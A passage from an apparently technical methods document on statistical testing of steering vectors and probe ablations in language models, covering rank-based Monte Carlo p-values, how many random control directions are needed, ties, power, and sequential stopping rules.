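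The problem is less severe for difference-of-means directions. If a concept has two classes, removing the difference between their means makes the two means equal. A linear probe then can't achieve a lower average log loss than a constant guess. Log loss is convex in the probe's score, so replacing every activation with its class mean can't raise the average loss. When the means are equal, this replacement gives every example the same score. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found a similar effect with many classes: after mean projection, a probe's accuracy on fine-grained part of speech fell from 90.0% to 16.7%, close to the 13.2% from always guessing the most common class. The guarantee covers only linear probes, on activations like those used to compute the means. The information may remain at other tokens or in a nonlinear form.

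A failed refit is also less conclusive than a successful one. In Zhao's experiment with Qwen2.5-3B, new probes trained after the ablation explained 27% of the variation in scores, down from 78%. But Zhao had only about 500 training sentences for each probe, so some information may have remained that the probes couldn't learn to detect.

### Comparing whole subspaces

Jiang used INLP to remove the information more thoroughly from small models with 128 dimensions, stopping when a new probe's accuracy fell to chance or after removing 100 directions. The control was a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. The table gives the loss of task accuracy as a fraction of the model's original accuracy above chance, so 1 means the model was reduced to guessing. In the permutation task, the model tracks the order of three items as they are rearranged. LSTM and GRU are older architectures that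 also carry a running state.

| Task and model | Loss after 32 directions: target / random | Directions at the end | Loss at the end: target / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets, Transformer | 0.83 / 0.04 | 100 | 0.93 / 0.59 |
| Brackets, LSTM | 0.57 / 0.28 | 100 | 0.86 / 0.63 |
| Brackets, GRU | 0.73 / 0.14 | 100 | 0.90 / 0.64 |
| Permutations, Transformer | 0.49 / 0.00 | 96 | 0.97 / 0.04 |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 0.98 / 0.00 | 66 | 0.97 / 0.00 |
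| Parity, Mamba | 0.37 / 0.00 | 72 | 0.46 / 0.00 |

On parity and permutations, removing the full subspace lowered performance by at least 78% in nine of the ten task-model combinations, while removing random subspaces lowered it by at most 4%. A random subspace of 66 to 100 dimensions carries about half to three quarters of the variance on average, so losing a large share of the variance had little effect by itself on these tasks. Removing a single probe direction lowered performance by at most 4.9%, which could have suggested that the models didn't use the information the probe decoded.

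On brackets, by contrast, the random subspaces were destructive. For the LSTM, a random subspace of the same size caused a loss of 0.63, so the loss of 0.86 from the tested subspace is weaker evidence that the model needed the information than it would seem without the control. Jiang therefore also compares all the models at 32 directions, where most of the random subspaces do little damage. At that size, the gap between the tested and random subspaces is wide for the Transformer, but the LSTM's control already causes a loss of 0.28, so the evidence for the LSTM is weaker.

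The same problem appeared in larger models with 768 dimensions, where Jiang removed up to 256. In Pythia-160M, a small Transformer, removing the target directions lowered performance on parity by 0.71, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.02. On brackets, the drops were 0.92 and 0.42. Only four of the 16 runs on these larger models reduced a new probe to chance, so most of them still didn't show what happens when the information is gone. In one run of the small Mamba model on parity, INLP reduced the probe to chance by removing only 23 directions, and the model solved the task as well as before.

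## Turning a rank into a p-value and choosing the number of directions

Once a researcher has run the target and m matched controls, the test depends on one count, b, the number of exceedances (controls whose effect is at least as large as the target's). The p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

For the sycophancy direction that beat all nine of its controls, b is 0 and m is 9, so p is 1/10.

### Where the formula comes from

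Suppose for now that no two effects are equal, and rank them from largest to smallest. If the target's effect and the m control effects are exchangeable, the target's effect is equally likely to have any of the m + 1 ranks. The number of control effects that exceed it is its rank minus 1, so each count from 0 to m has probability 1/(m + 1). If the observed count is b, a result at least as extreme is a count of b or fewer. There are b + 1 such counts, so their total probability is (b + 1)/(m + 1).

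The false-alarm rate at a threshold α follows directly:

P(p ≤ α) = ⌊α(m + 1)⌋/(m + 1)

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The rate is never above α, and it equals α when α(m + 1) is a whole number. At a 5% threshold, the rate is 5% with 19 controls and 1/21, or 4.8%, with 20. With nine controls it is zero, because no result can meet the threshold.

This is a Monte Carlo test, which compares an observed value with simulated values instead of a theoretical distribution. *Monte Carlo tests with nuisance parameters* (Dufour, 2006) proves the result for any m, assuming only exchangeability. A test with few controls is therefore valid, but it may have little chance of detecting an effect.

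The added ones are part of the calculation, though people sometimes take them for a convention. A user on a statistics mailing list asked about a program that had reported a p-value of 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ from 2,000 simulations. Ripley (2004), in *Monte Carlo p-value (was "question")*, replied with "a calculation, not a convention": when the observed value is the most extreme, the significance level from m simulations is 1/(m + 1), which is about 0.0005 for 2,000 simulations.

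### Why b/m is not a p-value

The more obvious formula, b/m, estimates the true exceedance rate q, which is the share of the whole null family that would do at least as well as the target on the same prompts. On average b/m equals q, but it can be low by chance when q is not, and a p-value has to allow for that.

*Permutation p-values should never be zero* works out how much this matters. If the target is just another draw from the null family, q is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For a given q, the number of exceedances among m independent controls has a binomial distribution. Averaging over q gives

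P(b) = ∫₀¹ C(m, b) qᵇ (1 − q)ᵐ⁻ᵇ dq = 1/(m + 1)

where C(m, b) is the number of ways to choose b controls out of m. This agrees with the argument from ranks. A researcher who rejects the null hypothesis whenever b/m ≤ α therefore has a false-alarm rate of

(⌊αm⌋ + 1)/(m + 1)

If the p-value is the number of exceedances divided by the number of controls, a test at a nominal 5% has a real false-positive rate of 17% with five controls, 9.5% with 20 and 5.9% with 100. With 19 controls the rate is exactly 5%, because a single exceedance gives a p-value of 1/19, just above the threshold, so only a result with no exceedances counts as significant.

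When b is 0, b/m is also 0, which passes any significance threshold. With five controls, one worthless direction in six would get this impossible p-value. The problem is worst when a study runs many tests. If a researcher tests 1,000 worthless directions against 99 controls each, about ten will have no exceedances and get a p-value of zero, which stays significant after any correction for multiple tests. The correct formula gives those ten a p-value of 0.01, which a correction can make non-significant.

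### Ties

Ties are common when the score is a count. If a study measures how many of 50 prompts produce the behaviour, there are only 51 possible scores, and several weak controls may share one. Ablation along random directions can leave every answer unchanged, so many controls may tie at zero change.

The safe rule is to count a tied control as an exceedance, which is why the definition includes effects "at least as large" as the target's. In the extreme case where neither the target nor any of 19 controls changes an answer, counting only strictly larger effects would give a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05, and a target that did nothing would pass every time. Counting the ties gives 20/20, or 1.

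The safe rule makes the test somewhat too strict. Dufour shows that breaking ties at random restores the exact false-alarm rate. The researcher gives each direction a random number and uses it to order tied directions. Suppose two of 19 controls tie with the target and none beats it. Counting both gives a p-value of 0.15, while random tie-breaking gives 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15 with equal probability. Hemerik and Goeman prove a similar result for label shuffles and point out that the test already depends on random draws, so a random tie-break is not objectionable in itself. But two people with the same measurements can then reach different verdicts. A score with finer gradations, such as the difference in log probability between two answers, avoids most ties.

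### Two-sided tests

Everything so far assumes that the researcher predicted which way the target would move the behaviour. If the researcher chooses the favourable side after seeing the result, the target can count as significant by ranking either first or last. With 19 controls, that means first or last of 20, which raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 10%.

If there is no prediction about the effect's sign, one option is to rank the effects by absolute size. The formula stays the same, and 19 controls are still enough for the 5% level. Another option is to calculate a p-value for each tail and double the smaller one. The lowest possible p-value is then 2/(m + 1), so the 5% level needs 39 controls.

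Ranking by absolute size works poorly when the controls have a nonzero average effect. In the sycophancy example, the nine controls changed the score by 6, −2, 3, 9, 1, −4, 5, 2 and 0 points, an average of about +2. Suppose the target had changed it by −8. The +9 control has a larger absolute effect, so the p-value is 0.20. If the effects are instead measured from the mean of all ten, which is 1.2, the target is 9.2 points away and the +9 control is 7.8 points away, so the target ranks first and the p-value is 0.10. The mean has to include the target so that the calculation treats it the same way as the controls. The researcher has to choose between these methods before seeing the effects.

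### Shuffles that repeat

Isotropic directions practically never repeat, but label shuffles can, and a shuffle may even reproduce the original labels. If the researcher draws shuffles without checking for repeats, the formula slightly overstates the p-value. The exact value is

p = (1/N) Σ F(b; m, k/N), summed over k from 1 to N

where N is the number of distinct labellings and F(b; m, k/N) is the probability of at most b exceedances in m draws when k of the N labellings do at least as well as the original.

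*Permutation p-values should never be zero* gives an example with two groups of five, which have 252 possible labellings, and 100 random draws. With no exceedances, the exact p-value is 0.0080 and the simple formula gives 0.0099. With four exceedances, the values are 0.0475 and 0.0495. The simple formula is therefore conservative, and its result differs little from the exact p-value unless the draws cover a substantial share of the possible labellings.

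If a researcher instead draws distinct shuffles that exclude the original labelling, the simple formula is exact and the test has more power for the same number of draws. A small number of pairs limits how low the p-value can go, and drawing more shuffles doesn't remove that limit.

### The smallest p-value each number of controls allows

The p-value can't be less than 1/(m + 1), the resolution floor, because b can't be less than 0. To pass at a threshold α, a target can have at most α(m + 1) − 1 exceedances, rounded down.

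| Control directions | Resolution floor | Exceedances allowed at 5% | Exceedances allowed at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | cannot pass | cannot pass |
| 3 | 0.25 | cannot pass | cannot pass |
| 5 | 0.167 | cannot pass | cannot pass |
| 9 | 0.10 | cannot pass | cannot pass |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0 | cannot pass |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0 | cannot pass |
| 99 | 0.01 | 4 | 0 |
| 199 | 0.005 | 9 | 1 |
| 499 | 0.002 | 24 | 4 |
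| 999 | 0.001 | 49 | 9 |

A test at the 5% level needs at least 19 controls, one at the 1% level needs 99, and one at the 0.1% level needs 999. A study that tests several targets or settings needs a stricter threshold for each test, and therefore more controls.

Using a number of controls that ends in 9 can give a test more power as well as round p-values. Silva and Assunção, in *Monte Carlo test under general conditions*, show that adding simulations lowers a test's power until there are enough to allow another exceedance. Take a target with a true exceedance rate of 1%. With 19 controls, it has an 83% chance of passing at the 5% level. With 38 controls, it still can't have any exceedances, but there are twice as many controls that could exceed it, so its chance of passing falls to 68%. With 39 controls, one exceedance is allowed and the chance of passing rises to 94%. The test with 38 controls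 is stricter, with a false-alarm rate of 1/39, or 2.6%, rather than 5%. For the same reason, 20 controls are very slightly worse than 19 for a researcher who only wants to know whether the target passes at 5%.

### How many other directions might do as well

A target that beats all 19 of its controls has a p-value of 0.05, but the data don't show that at most 5% of the null family could match it.

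If the true exceedance rate is q, the chance that m independent controls produce no exceedances is (1 − q)ᵐ. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − q)ᵐ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

For five controls the bound is 45%, for 20 it is 14% and for 99 it is 3%. For large m, it is close to 3/m. So if a vector beats all five random vectors it was compared with, nearly half of all random vectors might still do at least as well.

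The bound differs from the p-value because the p-value averages over all the exceedance rates that a worthless target could have, most of which would rarely produce a result with no exceedances. The bound has to hold for this particular target, whatever its rate. A study needs 59 controls without an exceedance to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the family would match the target. It needs 299 to show that fewer than 1% would.

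The estimated rate can also be uncertain when some control directions match or exceed the tested one. In Luo and colleagues' study, four of 320 label-shuffled directions matched the anti-sycophancy vector, giving an estimated rate of 1.25% with an exact binomial 95% interval of about 0.3% to 3.2%. The interval includes rates well below the study's 1% threshold, so the vector may have failed because of an unlucky draw. If the true rate is 1.25%, the vector would have about a 24% chance of passing at the same threshold with a new set of 320 shuffles.

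### The chance that a good target passes

A study can have enough controls to make passing at the 5% level possible and still have a high chance of missing a real advantage. The table gives the probability of passing, calculated from the binomial distribution, for targets with different true exceedance rates.

| True exceedance rate | 19 controls | 99 controls | 999 controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
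| 2% | 68% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 4% | 46% | 64% | 93% |
| 5% | 38% | 44% | 48% |
| 10% | 14% | 3% | under 0.1% |

With unlimited controls, every target with a rate below 5% would pass and every target above it would fail. With 19, a target at 4% fails more often than it passes, and one at 10% passes about one time in seven. *Barnard's Monte Carlo Tests* (Marriott, 1979) calls this a "blurred" critical region, meaning that a given value of the test statistic is significant only with a certain probability, and more simulations reduce the blur.

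How much this matters depends on the null family. In the earlier linear example, only about one isotropic direction in 1,500 did as well as a target with a cosine of 0.05 to the behaviour's gradient, so the target would pass with 19 controls about 99% of the time. Label-shuffled directions are much harder to beat. If 1.25% of them match or beat the target, it would pass at the 5% level 79% of the time with 19 shuffles and 99% of the time with 99. It should fail at the 1% level, but with 99 shuffles it would still pass 29% of the time.

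### What statisticians recommend

Most research on the number of simulations is about how much power a test loses by using a limited number instead of an unlimited one. According to Silva and Assunção, Hope showed in 1968 that power rises towards that of the best possible test as the number of simulations grows. The result assumes that a larger test statistic is always stronger evidence against the null hypothesis, and that each increase in the number of simulations is large enough to allow another exceedance.

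Jockel (1986), in *Finite Sample Properties and Asymptotic Efficiency of Monte Carlo Tests*, obtained bounds on the loss. In the simplified form that Davidson and MacKinnon (2001), in *Bootstrap Tests*, use, the share of the power lost is at most

√((1 − α)/(2πα(m + 1)))

The bound assumes that each further relaxation of the threshold adds less power than the one before. At the 5% level, a test can lose at most 39% of its power with 19 simulations, 17% with 99 and 5.5% with 999. At the 1% level, it can lose up to 40% with 99 simulations.

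Davidson and MacKinnon measured smaller losses. They simulated a simple test of whether a mean is zero, a million times per condition, and compared the version that uses 99 simulated values with the version that uses the exact distribution. The largest loss was at the 1% level, where the exact test detected the effect 62% of the time and the test with 99 simulations 50%. The loss shrank roughly in proportion to 1/(m + 1), faster than the bound suggests. They estimate that keeping the loss to about one percentage point takes about 399 simulations at the 5% level and 1,499 at the 1% level.

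These percentages are averages over many data sets, some with overwhelming evidence and some with borderline evidence. For one fixed steering vector, the equivalent would be an average over vectors fitted to different samples of training data. Using only 19 controls loses almost no power if the vector is far above all of them, but a lot if it is near the threshold. So 399 is a sensible choice for a researcher who doesn't know in advance which kind of vector it will be, but a valid test doesn't require that many.

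Silva and Assunção relax the threshold slightly, accepting slightly more false alarms in return for a guarantee about power that doesn't depend on assumptions about the shape of the power curve. With 999 controls and a threshold of 6%, any target that would pass an ideal test at 5% has at least a 91% chance of passing. With 9,999 controls and a threshold of 5.5%, the chance is at least 98.8%.

### Adding controls in stages

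Clear cases need few controls and borderline cases need many, so Davidson and MacKinnon suggest starting with 99. The researcher then uses a binomial test to check whether the true exceedance rate could plausibly lie on the other side of the threshold from the observed rate. If it could, the researcher roughly doubles the number of controls to 199, then 399, and so on up to a fixed limit such as 12,799.

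Suppose the threshold is 5% and the binomial test uses a 1% level. With no exceedances among 99 controls, the procedure would stop with a pass, because that outcome has a probability of only 0.6% if the true rate is 5%. With twelve or more, which has a probability of 0.4% at the same rate, it would stop with a failure. In their simulations, this version used between 325 and 1,368 draws on average and disagreed with the exact test in fewer than 1% of cases. In the hardest setting, the disagreement rate was 0.9%, compared with 2.1% for a fixed 1,999 draws.

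Adding controls only after a disappointing result raises the false-positive rate. Suppose a researcher tests a target against 19 controls and, if it fails, adds 80 more and tests it again. A target no better than the controls has a 5% chance of passing each test. The results are correlated because the second test reuses the first 19 controls, but the chance of passing at least once is still about 6.6%. The researcher can avoid this by fixing the number of controls in advance, or by fixing a stopping rule like Davidson and MacKinnon's that doesn't stop at the first borderline pass.

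### Twenty controls at each of 109 operating points

Raj's study of seven behaviours in four models shows what a moderate number of controls can establish. For each behaviour, Raj used validation data to choose a layer, then chose the coefficient with the largest effect among those that kept losses on three capability tests within a set limit. Removing duplicates and cases where the best coefficient was zero left 109 operating points. With these points fixed, Raj drew 20 new directions from each of three null families at every point and measured their effects on held-out questions. The table shows the number of points at which the target exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its 20 controls.

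| Model | Operating points | Isotropic, equal length | Label-shuffled | Isotropic, equal KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23 | 22 | 22 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 29 | 17 | 27 |
| Mistral 7B | 30 | 30 | 21 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24 | 24 | 19 | 20 |
| All | 109 | 105 | 79 | 92 |

A 97.5th percentile should leave 2.5% of the family above it, but 2.5% of 20 draws is half a draw, so software has to estimate the percentile from the largest one or two controls. If it uses the largest, a target no better than the controls exceeds it with probability 1/21, or 4.8%. A common default places the percentile about halfway between the largest and second-largest controls. A target can then pass even if one control exceeds it, and the false-alarm rate is about 6% or 7% for typical distributions, well over twice the implied 2.5%. Raj acknowledges the problem and treats the results as "descriptive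 evidence rather than a calibrated statistical significance test".

At any single operating point, the lowest p-value 20 controls can give is 0.048, and even then the true exceedance rate could be as high as 14%. In Mistral's KL-matched family, dropping the roughly four controls per point that couldn't be matched would raise that minimum to 1/17, or 0.059.

Individual passes and failures are also partly luck. With 20 controls, a target that 10% of the family would match has a 12% chance of beating them all, and a target that only 1% would match has an 18% chance of being matched by at least one. So the 79 points that passed against label-shuffled directions probably include some that would fail against a thousand controls, and the 30 that failed probably include some that would pass.

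The study's evidence is much stronger for the method as a whole. If every target were no better than the controls, about seven of the 109 would exceed the estimated percentile, but 79, 92 and 105 did. The points aren't independent, because several share a vector, but that could hardly explain such a large difference. A more serious limitation is that Raj chose each layer and coefficient to suit the target, then ran the controls only at those settings. This gives the target an advantage that comparing it with controls at the final setting doesn't remove.

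A properly calibrated 2.5% test would have needed at least 39 controls per point, and 199 would have allowed four exceedances. With three families and 109 points, 20 controls per family at each point means running 6,540 directions, and 199 would mean running 65,073. With this many operating points, it may be better to use the extra runs on the few points that the study's main claims depend on.

### What more controls cannot fix

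As the number of controls grows, the p-value settles near the true exceedance rate, so adding controls helps a target pass only if that rate is low. If 8% of the family would match or exceed the target, the target has a 21% chance of passing at the 5% level with 19 controls and almost no chance with 999.

Adding control directions does not change the size of the effect. If 999 controls each change a behaviour score by less than a tenth of a percentage point, a target that changes it by half a percentage point will have a p-value of 0.001. That target stands out clearly from the controls but would be of little use for steering. A study therefore needs to report the size of the effect, in the units of the behaviour score, next to the p-value.

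Drawing more control directions from an unsuitable null family makes the p-value more precise, but the comparison is still the wrong one. None of the 320 isotropic directions matched Luo and colleagues' vector. With 3,200, the p-value could have fallen from 0.003 to 0.0003, but the label-shuffled directions that did match the vector would have been just as strong an objection. Likewise, more isotropic controls in the earlier ablation example would lower the p-value without correcting the mismatch in variance.

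## What can be done when only a few control directions are affordable

Drawing a control direction takes almost no compute, but testing it means running the model again on every prompt and often grading every answer. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy on 153 open questions. Two models answered each question once without steering and once at each of two steering strengths, and three other language models each graded all 918 answers. Testing 19 controls alongside each vector, at both strengths, would have added 11,628 answers and 34,884 grades.

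The same number of graded answers can sometimes cover more controls if each direction gets fewer prompts. With 2,000 graded answers, a researcher could test the target and five controls on 333 prompts each, but the p-value couldn't fall below 0.17. Testing the target and 19 controls on 100 prompts each lowers that minimum to 0.05. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 points between directions and 50 between prompts, as in the earlier example. A target whose true effect is 20 points above the average control would then rank first of 20 about 87% of the time.

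### Many controls on a cheap score, a few on graded text

Measuring the difference in log probability between two fixed answers takes about one run of the model per prompt, while generating a written answer takes one run per token, plus grading. A study could therefore test 99 controls on the log-probability difference and grade written answers for only the target and 19 controls, chosen at random before anyone sees a score. The lowest possible p-value would then be 0.01 for the log-probability difference and 0.05 for the written answers.

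Using the low-compute measurement as evidence about written text assumes that a direction's effect on the measurement predicts its effect on the text. For the vectors Gao and colleagues tested, that assumption was often false.

| Behaviour and model | Change in log-probability difference | Change in grade for written answers (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama 2 13B | 3.81 | 2.72 |
| Hallucination, Llama 2 7B | 2.82 | 0.29 |
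| Refusal, Llama 2 13B | 3.76 | 0.10 |
| Refusal, Llama 2 7B | 2.80 | −0.36 |
| Sycophancy, Llama 2 13B | −0.66 | 0.49 |
| Sycophancy, Llama 2 7B | −0.29 | 1.74 |

The written answers used twice the steering coefficient, so we can compare the patterns in the two columns but not the sizes of the effects. The refusal vectors moved the low-compute score about as much as the hallucination vectors but had no clear effect on written answers. The sycophancy vector had no clear effect on the 7B model's low-compute score but a large effect on its written answers. In the last column, only 2.72 and 1.74 have confidence intervals that exclude zero.

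The researcher can check the assumption by correlating the two scores across the 19 controls that have both. If the correlation is weak, the rank among 99 is weak evidence about written text. A strong correlation supports the assumption, though the correlation may not hold for a target whose effect is far outside the controls' range.

The researcher could instead grade only the controls that score highest on a measure that is quick to compute. This can rule out a significant result but can't establish one. If five of the graded controls match the target's effect on written text, the p-value over all 99 controls is at least 6/100, whatever the effects of the others. If none of the graded controls match it, some of the ungraded ones still might.

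### A t test for one target and a few controls

Neuropsychologists often compare one patient with a small group of healthy people. They can use a test that Crawford and Howell proposed in 1998:

t = (x − x̄) / (s√(1 + 1/m)), with m − 1 degrees of freedom

For steering, x is the target's effect, and x̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the m control effects. According to *On comparing a single case with a control sample*, the null hypothesis is that the patient's score (here, the target's effect) comes from the population of control scores. The rank test has the same null hypothesis, but the t test also assumes that the effects are independent and normally distributed.

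The formula accounts for uncertainty in both the mean and the standard deviation estimated from the controls. If each effect has variance σ², the mean of m controls has variance σ²/m, so x − x̄ has variance σ²(1 + 1/m). Because σ is unknown, the researcher estimates it with s, which can be far off when m is small. The t distribution accounts for this error by having heavier tails than the normal distribution.

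With five controls, a one-sided test at the 5% level has four degrees of freedom and requires t to exceed 2.13. Multiplying by √1.2 gives 2.34, so the target has to be about 2.3 standard deviations above the control mean.

The first five controls in the sycophancy example changed the score by 6, −2, 3, 9 and 1 points. Their mean is 3.4 and their standard deviation is 4.28, so the target's effect must be at least 13.4 points to be significant at the 0.05 level. Its effect was 14 points, which gives t = 2.26 and a p-value of 0.043. By rank, the target is first of six, which gives a p-value of 0.17.

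A z-score leaves out both corrections. It divides x − x̄ by s and compares the result with a normal distribution, as if the mean and spread were known exactly rather than estimated from five controls. In this example, z is 2.48 and the p-value is 0.007, about a sixth of the correct value. The table shows the distance required at each test level and how often a z-score gives a false alarm even when the effects are exactly normally distributed.

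| Controls | Standard deviations above the control mean needed at 5% | Needed at 1% | False alarms from a z-score at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.37 | 8.04 | 14.5% |
| 5 | 2.34 | 4.10 | 10.4% |
| 9 | 1.96 | 3.05 | 7.9% |
| 19 | 1.78 | 2.62 | 6.3% |

An ordinary one-sample t test would be worse. It divides by s/√m, which measures only the uncertainty in the control mean, although a single new direction varies much more than a mean does. With five controls, its false-alarm rate is 22%. In *Single case research in neuropsychology*, Crawford and Garthwaite found that three of five t tests used for single patients were mathematically equivalent and gave more false alarms than a z-score.

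The t test can produce too many false alarms if the effects aren't normally distributed. Crawford, Garthwaite and colleagues (2006), in *Testing for a deficit in single-case studies*, simulated control groups with non-normal scores. Heavy tails alone raised the t test's false-alarm rate only modestly in small samples. When the scores were also skewed, the rate reached 9.96% for the t test and 14.31% for the z-score, compared with a nominal 5%.

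Control effects in steering experiments are likely to be skewed. If a behaviour occurs in 2% of unsteered answers, no direction can lower it by more than 2 points, but an unusual one might raise it by 20. If the control effects followed an exponential distribution, with most of them small and a few much larger, the t test with five controls would give a false alarm about 10% of the time.

Five controls are too few to reliably detect skew in their effects. The usual measure of skewness can't exceed 1.5 for five numbers, even when they come from an exponential distribution, whose skewness is 2. Measuring the behaviour in log-odds instead of percentages may reduce the skew, but the researcher has to choose the scale before seeing the effects.

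The smaller the p-value, the more it depends on the assumed shape of the tail. If the target in the example had an effect of 60 points, the t test would give a p-value of about 0.0001, which implies that only about one control direction in 7,000 would have so large an effect. Five controls are too few to establish that. It would be reasonable to report that the target is far outside the range of the controls and that the result is significant if the effects are roughly normal, without relying on the exact p-value.

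### Five fixed vectors as a baseline

Gao and colleagues used their five random vectors to estimate the average effect of a random vector, rather than to judge how unusual the target's effect was. They drew the vectors from a normal distribution with fixed seeds, scaled each to the length of the CAA vector, and used the same five for every prompt and answer format. Subtracting their average effect removes any general tendency for adding a vector of that length to favour one answer.

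Five controls can be enough to estimate a baseline from their mean effect, because the standard error of that mean is s/√5, less than half the standard deviation s of the individual effects. A null distribution requires more controls, since the p-value depends on how often a control has an unusually large effect. The study didn't rank the CAA vector among the five, and its confidence intervals describe variation between prompts, not between directions.

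Averaging over random vectors mattered most where the target had little effect. In one test, the researchers swapped the letters for "taboo" and "expected" and measured whether steering still favoured the intended meaning. The standardised effect averaged zero across five random vectors, but ranged from −0.17 to 0.18 depending on which one they subtracted. A study that used only one of those vectors could have reported a small effect in either direction. When the answers were whole words instead of letters, the effect ranged from 5.23 to 5.70 across the five vectors.

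Another experiment compared the part of the CAA vector that most affects the choice between letters with ten covariance-matched directions of the same length from the same subspace. That part moved the difference in answer probability towards the original letter by 0.207, compared with an average of 0.009 for the controls. It and the controls changed the overall distribution of answers by similar amounts, so a difference in strength is unlikely to explain the result. The study's p-value of less than 0.001 comes from a test over prompts, since ranking the part against ten controls can't give a p-value below about 0.09.

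The study describes no random controls for the written answers. The hallucination vectors raised the grade by 1.60 points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 2.44. This supports the claim that steering changed the answers, but whether the effect on written text is specific to those vectors remains untested.

### Extrapolating the tail

With more controls, a researcher can estimate the shape of the tail instead of assuming that it is normal. For many distributions, the values above a high threshold u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. If the target's effect is y above the threshold, its estimated p-value is

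p ≈ (share of controls above u) × (1 − ξy/σ)^(1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ its shape. When ξ is zero, the second factor becomes exp(−y/σ). With this sign convention, a negative ξ means a heavier tail, and a positive ξ means that the distribution ends at σ/ξ above the threshold.

Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2016), in *Faster permutation inference in brain imaging*, start with the ordinary p-value and keep it if it is well above the significance level, for example more than twice as high. Otherwise, they set u at the upper quartile of the permuted values and estimate the two parameters from the mean ȳ and standard deviation s of the excesses over u:

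ξ = (ȳ²/s² − 1)/2 and σ = ȳ(ȳ²/s² + 1)/2

They then test how well the curve fits and raise the threshold until the fit is good. If no threshold gives a good fit, they keep the ordinary p-value.

Suppose 25 of 100 control directions have effects above a threshold of 4 points, exceeding it by 2 points on average, and the target direction has an effect of 14 points. The target's effect is larger than every control's, so its ordinary p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099. The extrapolated p-value depends heavily on the standard deviation of the 25 excesses.

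| Standard deviation of the excesses | ξ | Extrapolated p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | −0.15 | 0.0037 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0.0017 |
| 1.6 | 0.28 | 0 |

If the true tail were exponential, samples of 25 would often vary this much. The p-value is zero because the fitted distribution ends about 9 points above the threshold, and the target is 10 points above it. When Winkler and colleagues fit a gamma distribution instead and the observed value falls beyond its end, they report the smallest p-value the permutations allow. The same rule would be sensible here.

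Even 100 controls are therefore few for this method. With 20 controls, only five values would be above the upper quartile, and with five controls there would be only one, which is too few to compute a standard deviation. *NLCD*, a method for finding causal relations between genes, uses far more, raising its number of permutations from 500 to 1,000 before fitting the tail.

Winkler and colleagues found that tail fitting kept the false positive rate at the nominal level and had about the same power as the other methods. Its conclusions differed from the reference analysis more often than those of some other methods, but they still recommend it for most purposes. For steering, it is most useful when a study has about a hundred or more controls and needs a p-value below the resolution floor, usually because it ran many tests.

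### Stopping when the answer is clear

A target that half of the first ten controls can match is very unlikely to pass, so running another 89 is mostly a waste. Besag and Clifford proposed a rule in 1991 that lets a researcher stop early and still report a valid p-value:

1. Choose h, the number of exceedances at which to stop, and M, the maximum number of controls.
2. Draw one control, match its strength, run it on all the prompts and compare its effect with the target's.
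3. If there have been h exceedances after l controls, stop and report p = h/l.
4. If M controls produce only g exceedances, with g less than h, report p = (g + 1)/(M + 1).

With h = 5 and M = 100, a target whose fifth exceedance is the 12th control gets a p-value of 5/12, or 0.42. Silva, Assunção and Costa (2009), in *Power of the Sequential Monte Carlo Test*, prove that at the 5% level this version has the same power as a fixed test with 99 controls. If the target is no better than the controls, the expected number of draws is about

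h + h ln((M + 0.5)/(h + 0.5))

which is between 19 and 20 here. Half of such targets need no more than nine. Raising M to 999 while keeping h at 5 would add no power at the 5% level, but would increase the expected number to 31.

Besag and Clifford's rule saves nothing on strong targets, because it stops early only for exceedances. Fischer, Barry and Ramdas (2024), in *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte-Carlo p-values*, remove this restriction by assuming the worst about the controls not yet drawn. After t controls with L exceedances, the fastest way to reach h would be for the next h − L controls all to be exceedances, so the p-value is

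p = h/(t + h − L)

If no control exceeds the target, the target passes at the 5% level after 95 controls with h = 5, or after 190 with h = 10. A researcher committed to 999 controls would have to run at least 950 to be sure that it passes.

In a study of ten targets, where eight do no better than their controls and two do far better, a fixed test with 99 controls per target takes 990 runs. The sequential test with h = 5 takes about 346 runs, or about 65% fewer, with 156 for the eight weak targets combined and 190 for the two strong ones. This reduction matters most for label-shuffled directions, which the researcher has to build separately for each target. The same isotropic controls can often be used for several targets for the same behaviour.

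The version that needs the fewest runs sets h to 1. The researcher runs up to 19 controls and stops at the first exceedance, since one is enough to rule out passing at 5%. The result is the same as running all 19, but a target no better than its controls needs only 3.5 control runs on average. A good target can still fail because of one unlucky draw, as it can when all 19 are run.

*Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) describes a test that tolerates some chance exceedances. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and, before each control, bets on whether it will be an exceedance. Under the null hypothesis, the target is just another draw, so after L exceedances among t − 1 controls, the next control is an exceedance with probability (L + 1)/(t + 1). The payouts are fair at those odds, so if the null hypothesis is true, the chance of ever turning one dollar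 into 20 is at most 5%. The p-value is 1 divided by the largest wealth reached so far.

Betting everything against an exceedance doubles the money after one control and multiplies it by 20 after 19, but a single exceedance loses it all. This is the version with h = 1. The recommended strategy spreads the bets, which gives a wealth of

W = (1 − F(L; t + 1, c))/c

where F is the probability of at most L successes in t + 1 trials with success rate c, and c is slightly below the significance level. With c = 0.04, a target passes at 5% after 39 controls with no exceedances or 73 with one. A target with up to five exceedances in 200 also passes. With c = 0.049, it takes 77 controls even with no exceedances, but the test can eventually pass targets closer to the 5% limit.

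Fischer and Ramdas also suggest giving up when the wealth falls below the significance level. With c = 0.04, this happens if the first control is an exceedance, so half of all worthless targets would need only one run. The p-value is valid whenever the researcher stops, so the researcher can also add controls after a disappointing result. Doing so with an ordinary rank test would raise its false-alarm rate.

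### Combining several behaviours or models

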